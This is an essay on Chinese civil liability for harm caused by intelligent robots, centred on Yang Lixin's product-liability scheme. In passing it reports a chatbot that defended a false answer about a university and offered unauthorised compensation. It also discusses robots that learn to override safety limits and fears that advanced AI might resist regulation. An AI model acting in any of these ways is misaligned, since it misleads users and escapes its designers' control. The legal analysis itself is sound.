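# Yang Lixin's rules for civil liability when intelligent robots cause harm

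## Yang Lixin's proposal and the law it starts from

Yang Lixin (杨立新) is a Chinese civil law scholar whose main field is tort, the law on when one private party must compensate another for harm. He has proposed that when an intelligent robot injures someone, the people who designed, made or sold it should pay, under the rules China already applies to defective goods. An intelligent robot here means a machine run by AI that can act without step-by-step human control. Yang's examples include self-driving cars and Sophia, a humanoid robot with Saudi citizenship. The robot itself would not pay, because Yang considers it a thing, however closely it resembles a person.

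Lawyers in several countries were already debating the legal status of intelligent robots when Yang took up the question. Yang and Fanaei (2023), in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*, trace part of the debate to the European Parliament, which in February 2017 backed proposals that included a possible "electronic personality" for robots. Some Chinese scholars wanted a limited legal personality for AI. Yang took the conservative side. He argued that civil law should keep its old division between persons and things, and that product liability should cover the damage robots cause. Under product liability, those who make or sell a product are liable for harm caused by a defect in it.

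### Yang's career and his writings on robots

Yang recalls publishing his first article on tort theory in 1981, after more than six years of court work, in *中国不法行為法の現状およびその主要な学術的観点*, a lecture of about 2000 on the state of Chinese tort law that survives in Japanese translation. When he wrote his first book on the subject, in 1985 and 1986, he had fewer than a hundred articles to draw on, and the textbooks of the day gave tort a few pages each. By his account, the book was the first Chinese monograph in the field (one note in the lecture dates it to 1987, another to 1988). His 1998 treatise ran to more than 700,000 characters. He describes his method as taking problems from judicial practice, solving them in theory and proposing a concrete way to handle the case. His work on robots reflects this method, as it discusses at length what a robot is and then lists who must pay compensation.

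He later held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing. In 2018 the Institute for European Tort Law published his *Tort Liability Law of China* in English in Vienna, its first book on Chinese tort law. By 2025 he was at Guangdong University of Finance and Economics in Guangzhou. Before he wrote about robots, he had already worked on the border between persons and things, writing on the legal personality of animals (2004) and of conjoined twins (2005), and on a court judgment about frozen human embryos (2014).

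Yang's 2018 article is titled 人工类人格：智能机器人的民法地位 ("Artificial quasi-personality: the civil-law status of intelligent robots"). "Artificial quasi-personality" is his label for a robot that resembles a person in some respects but is legally a thing. The 2023 article, written with Mehrnoush Fanaei, then a doctoral student in private law at Renmin, sets out the full liability scheme. It is in Persian and appeared in the Iranian journal *Modern Technologies Law*. Yang (2025), *地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究*, which he wrote alone, compares the rules that Chinese local governments have made for accidents involving self-driving cars.

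### Fault, presumed fault and no fault

Chinese tort law has three grounds for liability, which differ in whether carelessness matters and who has to prove it. Suppose a delivery robot runs down a pedestrian, who sues the manufacturer. Under fault liability, the pedestrian must show that the manufacturer was careless, for example by skipping a test that a competent firm would have run. Under presumed fault, the court assumes the manufacturer was careless unless it proves that it took proper care. Under no-fault liability, the manufacturer pays even if it took proper care. Yang and Fanaei call no-fault liability the strictest of the three, and it governs product liability.

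Chinese scholars took a long time to settle on this list. In his lecture Yang counted four camps. His own recognised fault, no-fault and "equitable" liability, under which a court may divide a loss between parties who were both blameless. The second, which included his Renmin colleague Wang Liming, replaced no-fault with presumed fault and treated no-fault liability as a special form of responsibility with no principle of its own. The third accepted only fault and no-fault, and the fourth accepted fault alone, with a few exceptions. The 2023 article lists fault, presumed fault and no-fault, so by then Yang had dropped equitable liability and added presumed fault, but kept no-fault.

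Whether liability requires fault matters a lot in practice for robots. Yang and Fanaei point out that AI products are so complex that an ordinary buyer cannot tell a sound one from a faulty one. Proving that somebody was careless while building it would be harder still, and under no-fault liability the victim does not have to prove this.

According to CMS's *Product Liability and Warranty Litigation in China*, a law firm's guide, a claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under consumer law, however, the business carries the burden of proof on the defect if a buyer finds it in a durable item, such as a car, a computer or a washing machine, within six months of receiving the item and a dispute follows. A self-driving car would seem to fall under that rule, and a household robot probably would too. But the rule is for consumers, so it would not help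 the pedestrian in the example, who bought nothing.

### What counts as a defect

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "defect", which is defined in the Product Quality Law, a statute that applies alongside general tort law. A product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people, or to property other than the product itself. It is also defective if it falls short of a state or industry standard meant to protect health, personal safety or property. According to CMS, Chinese courts have found defects in products' design, production and accompanying information.

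A producer can still be liable when its product meets the standard. CMS cites a case about a jelly snack that complied with national food safety standards and had warnings on the packet. The court still held the manufacturer liable, because children were the main customers and the danger to them was unreasonable. The same reasoning should apply to a robot maker that relies on technical standards regulators wrote for an earlier generation of machines.

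The first limb is harder to apply to a robot than to a jelly. A self-driving car will sometimes crash, and whether its danger is unreasonable depends on whether it is compared with an average human driver, the best rival system, or a car that never crashes. For Yang and Fanaei, the essential point is whether the car meets the standard it ought to meet. That is true, but it leaves open what the standard is and who sets it. Asking whether a designer left an unreasonable danger in a product also comes close to asking whether a careful designer would have removed it. In disputes over design, the definition of defect may therefore bring back some of the inquiry into carelessness that no-fault liability was supposed to avoid.

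### From the Tort Liability Law to the Civil Code

China's first modern product liability rules are in the General Principles of Civil Law of 1986, which gave tort a generous share of its little more than a hundred articles. Yang says the drafters borrowed from American law for these rules. The Tort Liability Law followed and took effect in July 2010. Wang (2010), in *侵权责任法的中国特色*, described it as summing up several decades of Chinese legislation, court practice and scholarship on tort, while borrowing critically from both of the world's main legal families.

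The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the Civil Code on 28 May 2020, according to Fudan University's *理论学习参考* (2020), a study reader for its staff. The code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced the Tort Liability Law, which had been in force for ten and a half years. The Product Quality Law stayed in force, but it is not fully consistent with the code. For instance, it gives victims two years to sue, while the code's general period is three. CMS thinks the longer period probably prevails in practice, and mentions a draft amendment that would write it into the Product Quality Law.

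Yang and Fanaei published their 2023 article more than two years after the Civil Code replaced the Tort Liability Law, yet they cite articles 43, 44 and 46 of the old law as if it were still in force. The error has limited effect because the code kept the product liability rules largely intact, as articles 1202 to 1207. The three articles they rely on are now articles 1203, 1204 and 1206. None of the six mentions robots or AI.

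### Two aims for liability

Yang and Fanaei want civil liability to compensate people hurt by robots and to steer AI development away from danger.

Robots in wide use are certain to hurt people. Self-driving cars have ever faster computers, more reliable sensors and software that learns, but they will still have accidents, and somebody must pay for the harm. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this, including those who want the robot itself to pay.

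The second and far more ambitious aim is to steer the development of AI. Yang and Fanaei worry that blind development could lead to situations outside human control. They compare AI to a nuclear explosion and report a growing fear among scientists and entrepreneurs that a stronger AI might resist every attempt to regulate it. Citing a 2018 work of Yang's, they argue that clear liability rules would guide the technology as well as relieve the damage, and would stop people from using it to harm themselves. A designer who expects to pay for the harm from every defect, even without having been careless, has good reason to look for defects before the robot goes on sale. This incentive is one of their two arguments for no-fault liability; the other is that it ensures victims are compensated.

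This account is plausible for car accidents, because they are frequent, a large company can afford the damages, and there is a victim to bring the claim. It is less plausible when the possible harm is greater. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds its assets, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it more careful. In the worst cases Yang and Fanaei have in mind, there might be nobody left to bring a claim. Their example of killer robots also fits product liability poorly, because a weapon that kills exactly the people it was built to kill is working as intended, though one that mistakes a surrendering soldier for a combatant may well be defective.

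They seem to recognize this, at least in part. They say that criminal law should deal with designers, producers and sellers who deliberately use AI to harm humanity, and that AI also needs national or international regulation. So by their own account, product liability can serve the first aim more or less alone but needs a lot of help to serve the second.

### Why Yang and Fanaei see no need for a robot statute

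Many people doubt that existing law can cope with robots, and Yang and Fanaei present the objection fairly. People who lose control of a system that learns and adapts may find it very hard to regain control. On this view, past hazards all came from human action, and AI is a new kind of hazard that the old rules were never meant for.

They reply that a robot is legally a manufactured thing, so product liability applies to it as it does to any other product, and that a court can always attribute the defect to some person or company. In support, they cite *Machines without Principals* (2014), by the American legal scholar David Vladeck, for the prediction that self-driving cars will probably make little difference to product liability. They conclude that legislators need not pass a separate law on robots, or rush to rewrite the concept of a natural person because one machine holds a passport.

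The argument could fail at its second step. A robot that keeps learning after its sale may do something no one designed it to do, and it is not obvious whether this is a defect or, if so, who is responsible for it. Yang and Fanaei answer that it is still a design defect and that the designer is responsible. If one accepts this answer, the old law can handle much of the problem, but anyone who considers it a fiction will want a new rule for such cases.

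The proposal's claim is also narrower than it first sounds, because it involves small amendments to the law. The articles it cites make the producer and the seller liable to the victim, and the proposal would add the designer. It would also make adjustments to suit how people design and build robots.

Wang Liming, who had written on tort with Yang, wanted broader changes to the law than Yang did. Wang (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, argued that AI called for adjustments across civil law, from personality rights and data to the way courts identify and assign tort liability. He thought the Civil Code, then still in draft, should respond while leaving room for the technology to grow. Wang (2022) was still writing about the challenge robots pose to the civil law system a year after the code took effect. The two were fairly close in substance, since "necessary adjustments" are compatible with keeping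 product liability as the base, but they disagreed about how much of the needed law already existed.

By 2025 Yang had moved some way towards Wang's position, at least on self-driving cars. He approves of the distinction that local regulations make between accidents with the self-driving system off and those with it on. With the system off, the ordinary rules for motor accidents apply to the human. With it on, product liability applies "in principle", but he now says that lawmakers must supplement and improve its rules until they form a proper system for self-driving cars. He treats the local regulations as trials that can inform a future national law. He still starts from product liability, as he and Fanaei did in 2023, but he has lost most of his confidence that the existing rules are enough for cars.

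Under Yang's 2023 scheme, a robot counts as a product. A victim who can prove a defect may claim from the designer, the producer or the seller without proving that any of them was careless. Whoever pays can then recover the money from the party responsible for the defect, or from an outsider, such as a hacker, who caused it. The producer has a defence if science could not have revealed the defect when the robot went on the market. It must still monitor the robot, and once the defect appears, it must issue a warning and recall the robot. If it fails to do so in time, it is liable for the harm. Owners are liable for harm caused by their own carelessness.

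## Why the robot is a product and cannot itself be liable

To show that a robot cannot be a person in law, Yang and Fanaei ask what makes someone a natural person, the civil-law term for a human being with rights and duties. They use the criteria Yang set out in 2005: a body and brain, an independent will, and the ability to play a social role. They consider the brain the most important, and hold that someone whose brain has died is no longer a person, even if the body lives on.

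A robot is made of circuits rather than cells, so it does not meet the requirements of a human body and brain. Surprisingly, Yang and Fanaei conclude that it does have something similar to a human will. People give a robot its initial will, but machine learning can develop it further, much as AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, learned from its defeats. Yang and Fanaei also grant some humanoid robots a social role, because Sophia attends conferences, answers interviewers and holds Saudi citizenship. But Sophia is poor evidence for this, because its developers turned out to have planned its clever interview answers in advance, as Shi Guanbin (2019) mentions in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, a study sympathetic to legal personality for AI.

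Later in the article, Yang and Fanaei partly withdraw their concession about the robot's will and social role, writing that people put both into the robot and control them. Either way, the robot fails the test, because a natural person needs all three elements and better software cannot give a robot a human body.

If the robot is not a person, it must be a thing, since Yang allows nothing in between. He had already defended this position in a dispute over frozen embryos, rejecting the Wuxi Intermediate People's Court's 2014 description of them as something in transition between persons and things. He does, however, rank things in three classes, from ordinary things such as movable property, through special things such as natural forces and securities, to "ethical" things such as animals and rare plants at the top. He puts robots in the top class and calls their position there "artificial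 quasi-personality." He and Fanaei fear that a law that treated robots as ordinary objects could not properly protect or restrict them.

The label makes almost no difference to the argument about compensation, because a robot vacuum cleaner and Sophia are both things, and their makers would pay under the same rules.

A separate claim, that robots can act on their own but cannot bear the consequences, does affect compensation. Yang and Fanaei argue that if Sophia's system failed and it injured someone, its citizenship would not help the victim, because nobody could punish Sophia or make it pay damages. Liability must therefore fall on whoever was responsible for the robot when the harm occurred.

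### Companies have no brain either

Shi challenges the biological premise in Yang's 2018 article with the example of companies, which have no body or brain but regularly pay damages. Civil codes long ago separated the legal "person" from the human being because companies were useful to people. Shi adds that mental ability cannot be the test even for humans, since the law recognises people who lack all legal capacity, such as small children, as persons. If that is right, Yang's three elements describe a typical adult but do not state the conditions for legal personality. They do show that a robot is not a natural person, but hardly anyone in the debate thinks it is one. Supporters of legal personality for robots want legislators to create a limited status for them, as they once did for companies.

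Yang and Fanaei answer briefly that legal persons are made up of natural persons. Feng Jie's fuller account, in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (2019), sets two conditions for a legal subject. It must be able to understand rights and duties and adjust its conduct to them, and the law must have a good reason to grant it the status. A company meets the first condition through its people. Its officers decide and sign, the law attributes their acts to the company, and damages come out of property that belongs collectively to the members. It meets the second because keeping its property separate from its members' protects investors and the company's creditors. A robot has no members, and no human's decisions count in law as the robot's own.

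For this reason Feng Jie compares robots to animals. A chimpanzee that is beaten for stealing another's banana will stop doing it, but it has learned only that stealing leads to a beating and does not understand that theft is wrong. Feng Jie thinks a learning robot adjusts its behaviour in the same way. The article also cites a New York court that refused a writ of habeas corpus for two chimpanzees in 2015, partly because they could not bear legal duties.

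The psychological half of this argument seems weak. A newborn has no grasp of norms but is still a person. It was also easier in 2019 to say that machines have no understanding of "ought". A chatbot can now explain at length why theft is wrong, and it is hard to say what further test it would have to pass. The other half of the argument, about what anyone would gain from making the robot a person, is stronger.

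### A robot with money of its own

If the only obstacle to holding Sophia liable is that it owns nothing, a legislature could give it property. The European Parliament moved in this direction in a 2017 resolution. It asked the European Commission to consider, in the long term, making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for the damage they cause.

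Guo Shaofei (2018), in *“电子人”法律主体论*, adopts the term and would extend it to AI systems without a body. Guo argues that such systems already act with too much autonomy to count as mere objects, and cites three precedents. In 2010 Paro, a Japanese therapy robot shaped like a baby seal, was entered in a family register with its inventor as father. In 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that its self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law. The third precedent is Sophia's citizenship. These are weak precedents for liability, because none of them required a machine to pay compensation. The American letter concerned how vehicle safety standards applied to Google's cars. Yang and Fanaei object that the personality would be that of the owner hiding behind the robot, and they note that the European proposal never became law.

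Shi offers a much more concrete design. The robot would become a new kind of civil subject, alongside natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations, but people would still own it. From the day it left the factory, each robot would have compulsory insurance to cover harm it caused, much as a company starts out with registered capital. The owner would hold the robot's earnings, which would also be available to victims, though the insurance would pay first. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to stop taking part in civil life, and an owner who let it continue would be jointly liable for everything it did.

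Suppose a delivery robot with 1 million yuan of insurance and 200,000 yuan of earnings causes an injury costing 2 million yuan (the figures are invented). The insurance and earnings would leave 800,000 yuan unpaid, which the victim could recover only if the manufacturer were also liable. In an earlier article, *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (2018), Shi placed the insurance alongside product liability, so presumably the victim could still sue. But then the victim would be relying on existing product liability law for the remaining 800,000 yuan, and the insurer could pay its share without the law treating the robot as a person.

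Feng Jue, in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, a symposium paper on self-driving cars, argues against separate assets on economic grounds. Founding a company gathers scattered money so that it can be used for business, while giving every car its own fund divides the money and leaves it idle until there is a crash. It also allocates money badly, since most cars will never need their fund and a few will need far more than it contains. Insurance handles this uneven need by pooling the risks.

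This objection is strong against a separate pot of money for each car, which some Chinese scholars have proposed. It is weaker against Shi, whose pot is an insurance policy and so already draws on a pool. Feng Jie makes a better argument against Shi's position, which is that owners and makers can pay directly, set up a compensation fund or buy compulsory insurance without the robot being a legal subject. Motor insurance, for example, has never required the car to be a legal subject. Feng Jie also imagines a dog owner who sets aside a sum as the dog's "own" property and tells the person it bit to claim only against that sum. Everyone would see this as a way to avoid paying.

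Feng Jue also denies that having property creates legal personality. Defenders of giving robots their own assets sometimes appeal to Roman law, under which a father or master could let a son or slave trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*, and was liable for the resulting debts only up to the fund's value. Feng Jue replies that sons and slaves could use such a fund because they were human beings who could already reason and bargain. A car's fund would only be held to pay claims. Feng Jue concludes that manufacturers should be liable with all their assets. One reason to favor this is that a software failure can spread over a network and disable many cars at once, and a fund built for ordinary accidents may be too small to cover the damage.

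The biological premise does not prove that a robot cannot be liable, because companies are liable without being biological. The robot's lack of assets does not prove it alone either, because a legislature could remedy that. A practical dilemma does support the conclusion. If victims can recover only from the robot's assets, makers escape part of the cost of their defects. If victims can recover more than that, giving the robot legal personality adds little. Yang and Fanaei do not put it this way, but this reasoning supports their result. Even Shi concedes that existing law can still handle the problems and that the change is not urgent.

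Yang and Fanaei are less consistent about the future. They insist that no robot, however advanced, will become a person. Yet they also report, citing a 2017 book by Jin and without rebutting it, the view that product liability suits robots only for now, and that robots should bear liability themselves once the law gives them personality. If robots one day traded for themselves and built up property, the dilemma would weaken, and the case against robot liability would have to rest on the biological premise, which cannot support it.

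### From thing to product

Yang and Fanaei argue that robots are products because people design and manufacture them. Being a thing is not enough, since wild animals are also things, and Yang ranks them in the same top class as robots, but nobody is liable for defects in them. The Product Quality Law covers goods processed or made for sale, which easily includes household robots.

Software is harder to classify as a product than a robot is. Zhang, in *Artificial Intelligence Infringement*, argues that until AI becomes a civil subject it is only a product with special functions, so product liability should govern it. This overlooks AI that a company supplies as a service, which is neither a person nor a product. The omission also matters for Yang and Fanaei, because their article discusses software that has no body, including Ross, a legal research program, and a Japanese insurer's system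 for calculating payments to policyholders.

The Hangzhou Internet Court has now ruled on this point, in a case that 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) describes in detail. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave false information about one of the university's campuses. When the user corrected it, the chatbot maintained that its answer was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it proved wrong. It admitted the error only after the user supplied the university's own admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the chatbot.

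The court held that AI is not a civil subject and cannot make a legally binding declaration, either for itself or as the company's agent. The offer of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company either. The company had not used the chatbot to convey that promise or shown that it would be bound by the chatbot's output, and ordinary users could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer.

Yang would agree with all of this. But the court then held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so the ordinary fault rule in article 1165 of the Civil Code applied. It reasoned that the service had no specific use and no workable standard for quality inspection, that its output was not normally highly dangerous, and that the provider could not sufficiently foresee or control what the model would generate. It also reasoned that no-fault liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back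 the AI industry.

The user lost under the fault rule. The court found no fault because the company had displayed prominent warnings that answers might be wrong and had used common industry techniques to improve accuracy, such as having the model consult retrieved documents before answering. The court also found no proof of loss and no causal link between the false answer and the user's decisions about applying. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the judgment to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG puts the dismissal in January 2026. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes the judgment as the first Chinese ruling of its kind.

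The case matters to Yang's argument because the court accepted his premise about personality but still did not apply product liability. A physical robot is an easier case for product liability than a chatbot. A self-driving car has a specific use, and inspectors can test its brakes and sensors. It is also heavy and fast enough to kill someone, whereas the chatbot's user complained only of a missed opportunity and wasted expense. One of the court's judges drew a similar contrast in 浙江法治报, writing that traditional products have a physical form and fairly fixed functions and risks, while a chatbot produces a new answer each time.

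The court's other two reasons are a bigger problem for Yang because they also apply to robots. The maker of a robot that learns may be no more able to foresee its behaviour than the chatbot company was, yet Yang would still call the result a design defect. Strict liability could also slow the robot industry. A court could use these reasons against no-fault liability for robots, but it would first have to explain why a machine that someone built and sold is not a product.

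The judgment is unlikely to end the dispute even for software, because it comes from a court of first instance and other Chinese courts do not have to follow it. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who praised the ruling in 浙江法治报, said that scholars disagree sharply about the basis of liability for generative AI. Zheng Zhifeng had argued before the case, in *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), that a product need not be tangible and that even information generated by AI could be a product. Zheng would classify each type of AI as a product or a service, and wants legislators to coordinate revisions to the Product Quality Law with a future AI law.

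Sorting by type will be difficult when one machine does both jobs. If a care robot that runs on a language model crushes a patient's hand while lifting him, the case looks like ordinary product liability. If the robot tells him to take twice the right dose of his medicine, the harm comes from a generated answer, much as in the Hangzhou case, but here the harm is a physical injury. The patient's lawyer would argue that the advice came with the robot the family bought. The manufacturer would probably reply that the robot worked perfectly and the advice was a service.

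## Who pays the victim and who bears the loss

Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, who loses 200,000 yuan in medical bills and wages. The restaurant that owns the robot bought it from a local dealer. The dealer bought it from a manufacturer, which licensed the driving software from a separate company. The pedestrian sues the dealer, which is easy to find.

The pedestrian can sue the dealer despite having no contract with it. Anyone whose rights a defective product harms may sue, whether or not they bought it, as Dai, Li and Yuan explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners. The pedestrian must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. If the claim succeeds, the dealer owes the full 200,000 yuan, even if it sold the robot as it arrived from the factory.

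The dealer can then recover the money from whoever caused the defect. Yang and Fanaei keep this two-stage structure for robots. A seller who was not at fault bears only intermediate liability, so it pays the victim and then claims the money back from the producer or the designer. A seller whose own fault made the robot defective bears final liability.

A dealer with intermediate liability can still lose money. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the dealer has nobody to recover from. Even a successful claim may leave it out of pocket, because CMS notes that each side in a Chinese lawsuit generally pays its own lawyers. In effect, the rule moves the risk of an insolvent manufacturer from the pedestrian to the dealer. That seems fair, since the dealer, unlike the pedestrian, chose the supplier and could have asked for a guarantee.

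### Articles 41 to 44 and their successors

Articles 41 and 44 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Tort Liability Law of P. R. China* (2009) reappear word for word as articles 1202 and 1204 of the National People's Congress' *Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2020). Article 1202 makes the producer liable for harm caused by a defect. Under article 1204, if a third party such as a carrier or warehouse keeper is at fault for the defect, the producer or seller pays the victim and then recovers from the third party. Article 1203 repeats article 43 of the 2009 law with slight changes of wording. It lets the victim claim from either the producer or the seller, and gives each of them a right of recourse against the other.

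After paying the victim, the dealer can recover from the manufacturer if the manufacturer caused the defect, even without fault, but a manufacturer that pays can recover from the dealer only if the dealer's fault caused the defect.

Article 42 of the old law, which has no counterpart in the code's product liability chapter, made a seller liable if its fault had caused the defect, or if it could name neither the producer nor its own supplier. Read alone, it could suggest that a blameless seller who could name its supplier owed the victim nothing, although article 43 let the victim claim from any seller. Ning and Li (2021), working from the old law in *The Challenge of AI Damage to Traditional Tort Law and Legislative Response*, wrote both that a seller escapes liability if it was not at fault and that the victim may claim from the seller. These statements are compatible only if the first concerns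 final liability. The removal of article 42 leaves less room for this confusion. It does not help a dealer who cannot name its supplier, because the dealer must still pay the pedestrian and has nobody to pursue afterwards.

### Why this is not ordinary joint and several liability

CMS describes the producer and the seller as jointly and severally liable. This is accurate enough from the pedestrian's side, since the pedestrian can make either company pay the full amount. Yang and Fanaei nevertheless deny that it is joint and several liability, because of how the rules determine which company bears the loss after the victim has been paid.

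Under ordinary joint and several liability, each party's share matches its responsibility. If the court cannot determine the shares, article 14 of the Tort Liability Law makes them equal. A party that paid more than its share can recover the excess. Two careless firms that together caused a loss of 200,000 yuan might each bear 100,000 yuan. A dealer who did not cause the defect has no share, so it can recover the whole 200,000 yuan, but a dealer whose fault caused the defect recovers nothing.

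Chinese scholars call this arrangement "untrue" joint and several liability. Cheng (2025), in *The Legalization of Joint Liability and Partial Joint Liability*, lists it as a separate form of tort liability. Zhang Zhengzhang (2018), in *The Origin and Practical Analysis of the Untrue Joint Obligation Theory*, traces the theory to two German jurists and notes that most German scholars have since abandoned it. The label matters little for robots because article 1203 sets out the recourse directly.

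All-or-nothing recourse works well when one company caused the defect. But Yang and Fanaei give no rule for dividing the loss when two companies contributed to it, for example when one supplied a slightly crooked camera and the other supplied software that handles crooked cameras badly. A court could apply article 1172 of the code by analogy. Under that article, people who separately cause the same harm bear shares according to their responsibility, or equal shares if the court can't determine how responsible each one is.

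The outcome is worse if nobody can establish which company caused the defect. The dealer can recover from the manufacturer only by showing that the manufacturer caused it, so the loss may stay with whichever company the pedestrian happened to sue. Splitting the loss equally would be fairer.

### Adding the designer

Yang and Fanaei's main change is to make the designer liable alongside the producer and the seller. They argue that a robot's computer system is so complex that only a specialist designer can control its risks. The designer would be liable for design defects and the producer for manufacturing defects. The change makes no difference if one company does both jobs, because it bears both liabilities.

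Others also want the designer to be an independent defendant. Ning and Li point out that designers and producers are often separate companies, partly to isolate risk, and they think it unreasonable to hold the producer liable for a flaw in someone else's software. Zhang Anyi makes the same proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Infringement*.

This division is less clear for faulty warnings. Ning and Li say a self-driving car has a manufacturing defect if a tyre is substandard, and a warning defect if its maker failed to explain how to operate it. Yang and Fanaei mention defective information but do not say whether the designer or the producer should be liable for it.

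Warnings can also decide whether a product is defective. Dai and colleagues describe a case before the Taizhou Intermediate People's Court about an automatic emergency braking system that could not detect certain targets in some situations. The manual had clearly warned users of this limitation, and the court held that the system was not defective. If courts applied this reasoning to pedestrians and other bystanders, who have never seen the manual, a designer could avoid liability by adding a warning instead of fixing the software.

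Neither the Tort Liability Law nor the Civil Code names the designer among those liable for a defective product. A court could get around this by reading "producer" broadly and treating the software company as the producer of its software. CMS thinks software should count as a product and describes this as the prevailing opinion. But a court that saw the software as a service, as the Hangzhou Internet Court saw the chatbot, would reject the argument.

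Another possibility is to treat the outside designer as a third party under article 1204. The manufacturer would pay the pedestrian and then recover from the designer, but only if the designer was at fault. The pedestrian could not use that article to sue the designer directly. Legislators would have to amend the code to adopt the full scheme, which allows direct claims without proof of fault. The amendment might add only a few words, but it would make a whole class of companies liable without fault.

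Adding the designer as a defendant would help victims mainly when the manufacturer and the dealer are both insolvent, because the pedestrian can already claim the full loss from either. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article on liability for deployed AI, opposes making developers the first defendants, partly because victims should be able to get compensation in one place. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft statute by a group of scholars that does not include Yang Lixin, also names only the producer and the seller as defendants when an AI product is defective. The stronger reason for adding the designer is that the company best placed to improve the design would then bear the final loss from bad design.

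### Where the 200,000 yuan ends up

The dealer has paid the pedestrian, and now someone must work out who caused the defect. The software company may have failed to design the robot to recognise someone crouching to tie a shoe, a factory worker may have fitted a camera crooked, or the dealer's mechanic may have replaced the brakes with a cheaper set before delivery.

| Cause of the accident | What the dealer can recover | Who bears the final loss under Yang and Fanaei's scheme | Who bears it under the Civil Code |
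|---|---|---|---|
| Software cannot recognise a crouching person | 200,000 yuan | The software company, as designer | The manufacturer, unless it can pass the loss on to the software company |
| Crooked camera | 200,000 yuan | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Cheaper brakes | Nothing | The dealer | The dealer |

The scheme changes the outcome only in the software case. To recover from the software company under the current code, the manufacturer would need either a contract that allows it or proof that the company was at fault. In the brake case, the pedestrian could instead have sued the manufacturer, which would have paid 200,000 yuan and recovered it from the dealer.

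### Robots that break their own rules

Suppose instead that the designers programmed the robot to slow down near people, but it learned over thousands of deliveries not to. Yang and Fanaei still call this a design defect, and the designer still pays. Ning and Li defend a similar position with the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drift and causes an accident while parking that way. The designers decide what the car can learn, and they should not have let it learn to drift.

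The argument also has a legal advantage. If the defect is the robot's capacity to learn to get past a safety limit, the defect existed when the robot left the factory, so the designer cannot say that it arose during use.

Treating a robot's unexpected harmful behaviour as a design defect is convincing when the designer could have built in a limit the robot could not override. It is much less convincing when no known safeguard would have prevented the behaviour. If every harmful surprise counts as a design defect, the victim need only show that the robot did something unexpected and hurt someone, and the statutory requirement of an unreasonable danger no longer excludes anything. Yang and Fanaei do not distinguish these cases, so their rule makes designers liable for any unexpected harm a learning robot causes.

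### Hackers

A hacker might also have taken control of the robot and driven it into the pedestrian. Yang and Fanaei place hackers among the third parties covered by article 44, now article 1204. The manufacturer or the dealer pays first and then recovers from the hacker, who bears final liability. Ning and Li also put the final loss on the hacker. But the hacker will often be impossible to find or unable to pay, and the loss will then stay with the company that compensated the pedestrian.

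Article 1204 applies only if the third party's fault caused a defect in the product. If the hacker got in because every robot had the same factory password, the robot was arguably defective from the start and the pedestrian does not need article 1204. It would then be odd for the software company to pass the whole loss to the hacker, since its own mistake made the attack possible. Yang and Fanaei's rule has no exception for this case.

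The difficult case is a robot that was sound and secure when the dealer sold it, but whose software the hacker altered a year later. Under the Product Quality Law, a producer is not liable if it proves that the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation. If that exemption applies against the pedestrian, the manufacturer does not have to pay first. The pedestrian can still rely on article 1175 of the code, which makes third parties liable for harm they cause, but would have to sue the hacker.

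CMS considers it unclear whether the exemption defeats the victim's claim or matters only when the producer and the seller divide the loss between themselves. Article 1204 somewhat supports the second reading. A carrier usually damages goods after they leave the producer, yet the article implies that the producer may have to pay the victim for the carrier's mistake. If the exemption always defeated the victim's claim, the producer would rarely have to pay for such a mistake.

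On that reading, Yang and Fanaei could be right even about the sound robot. But a carrier is part of the distribution chain that the companies arranged, and its mistake normally happens before the customer receives the goods. A hacker who attacks a year after the sale has no connection to the companies or the carrier. A court could therefore accept the rule for carriers but refuse to extend it to hackers.

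The answer might also depend on how much control the manufacturer kept. Zheng argues that courts should consider updates and self-learning when they apply the exemption for later defects. A manufacturer that regularly updates the robot's software can still protect it against attacks, so it has a weaker claim to the exemption than one whose involvement ended at the sale. The dealer usually has no such control, so it is a poor choice to bear the loss when nobody can find the hacker.

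### Proving a defect in software nobody can read

The pedestrian doesn't have to prove carelessness but may still struggle to prove the defect. An engineer can see that a camera is crooked, but Ning and Li doubt that even specialists could reliably identify a flaw in a complex AI system's algorithm. Yang and Fanaei propose nothing to ease this burden of proof.

Ning and Li would reverse the burden of proof, but only for design defects. The victim would have to show from the robot's outward behaviour that its design caused the harm. The designer would then be liable unless it proved that the design was not defective or that the defect did not cause the harm. Zhang Anyi also supports reversing the burden, and Zheng proposes a presumption of causation.

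In the example, the pedestrian might show that the robot drove straight ahead in daylight although its brakes and cameras worked. The software company would then have to defend its design. But the pedestrian sued the dealer, who has never seen the code. Ning and Li put the burden on the designer and do not explain what happens when the victim sues someone else. Unless the presumption also applied to the dealer, victims who wanted to use it would have to give up suing the dealer, the easiest defendant to find.

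Proof may sometimes be easier than they fear, as their own discussion of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, suggests. In that crash, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg. They consider the car defective if it failed to detect her or reacted too slowly, but not if it detected her and could not have avoided the collision. The car's records could settle much of this without anyone explaining how the algorithm works.

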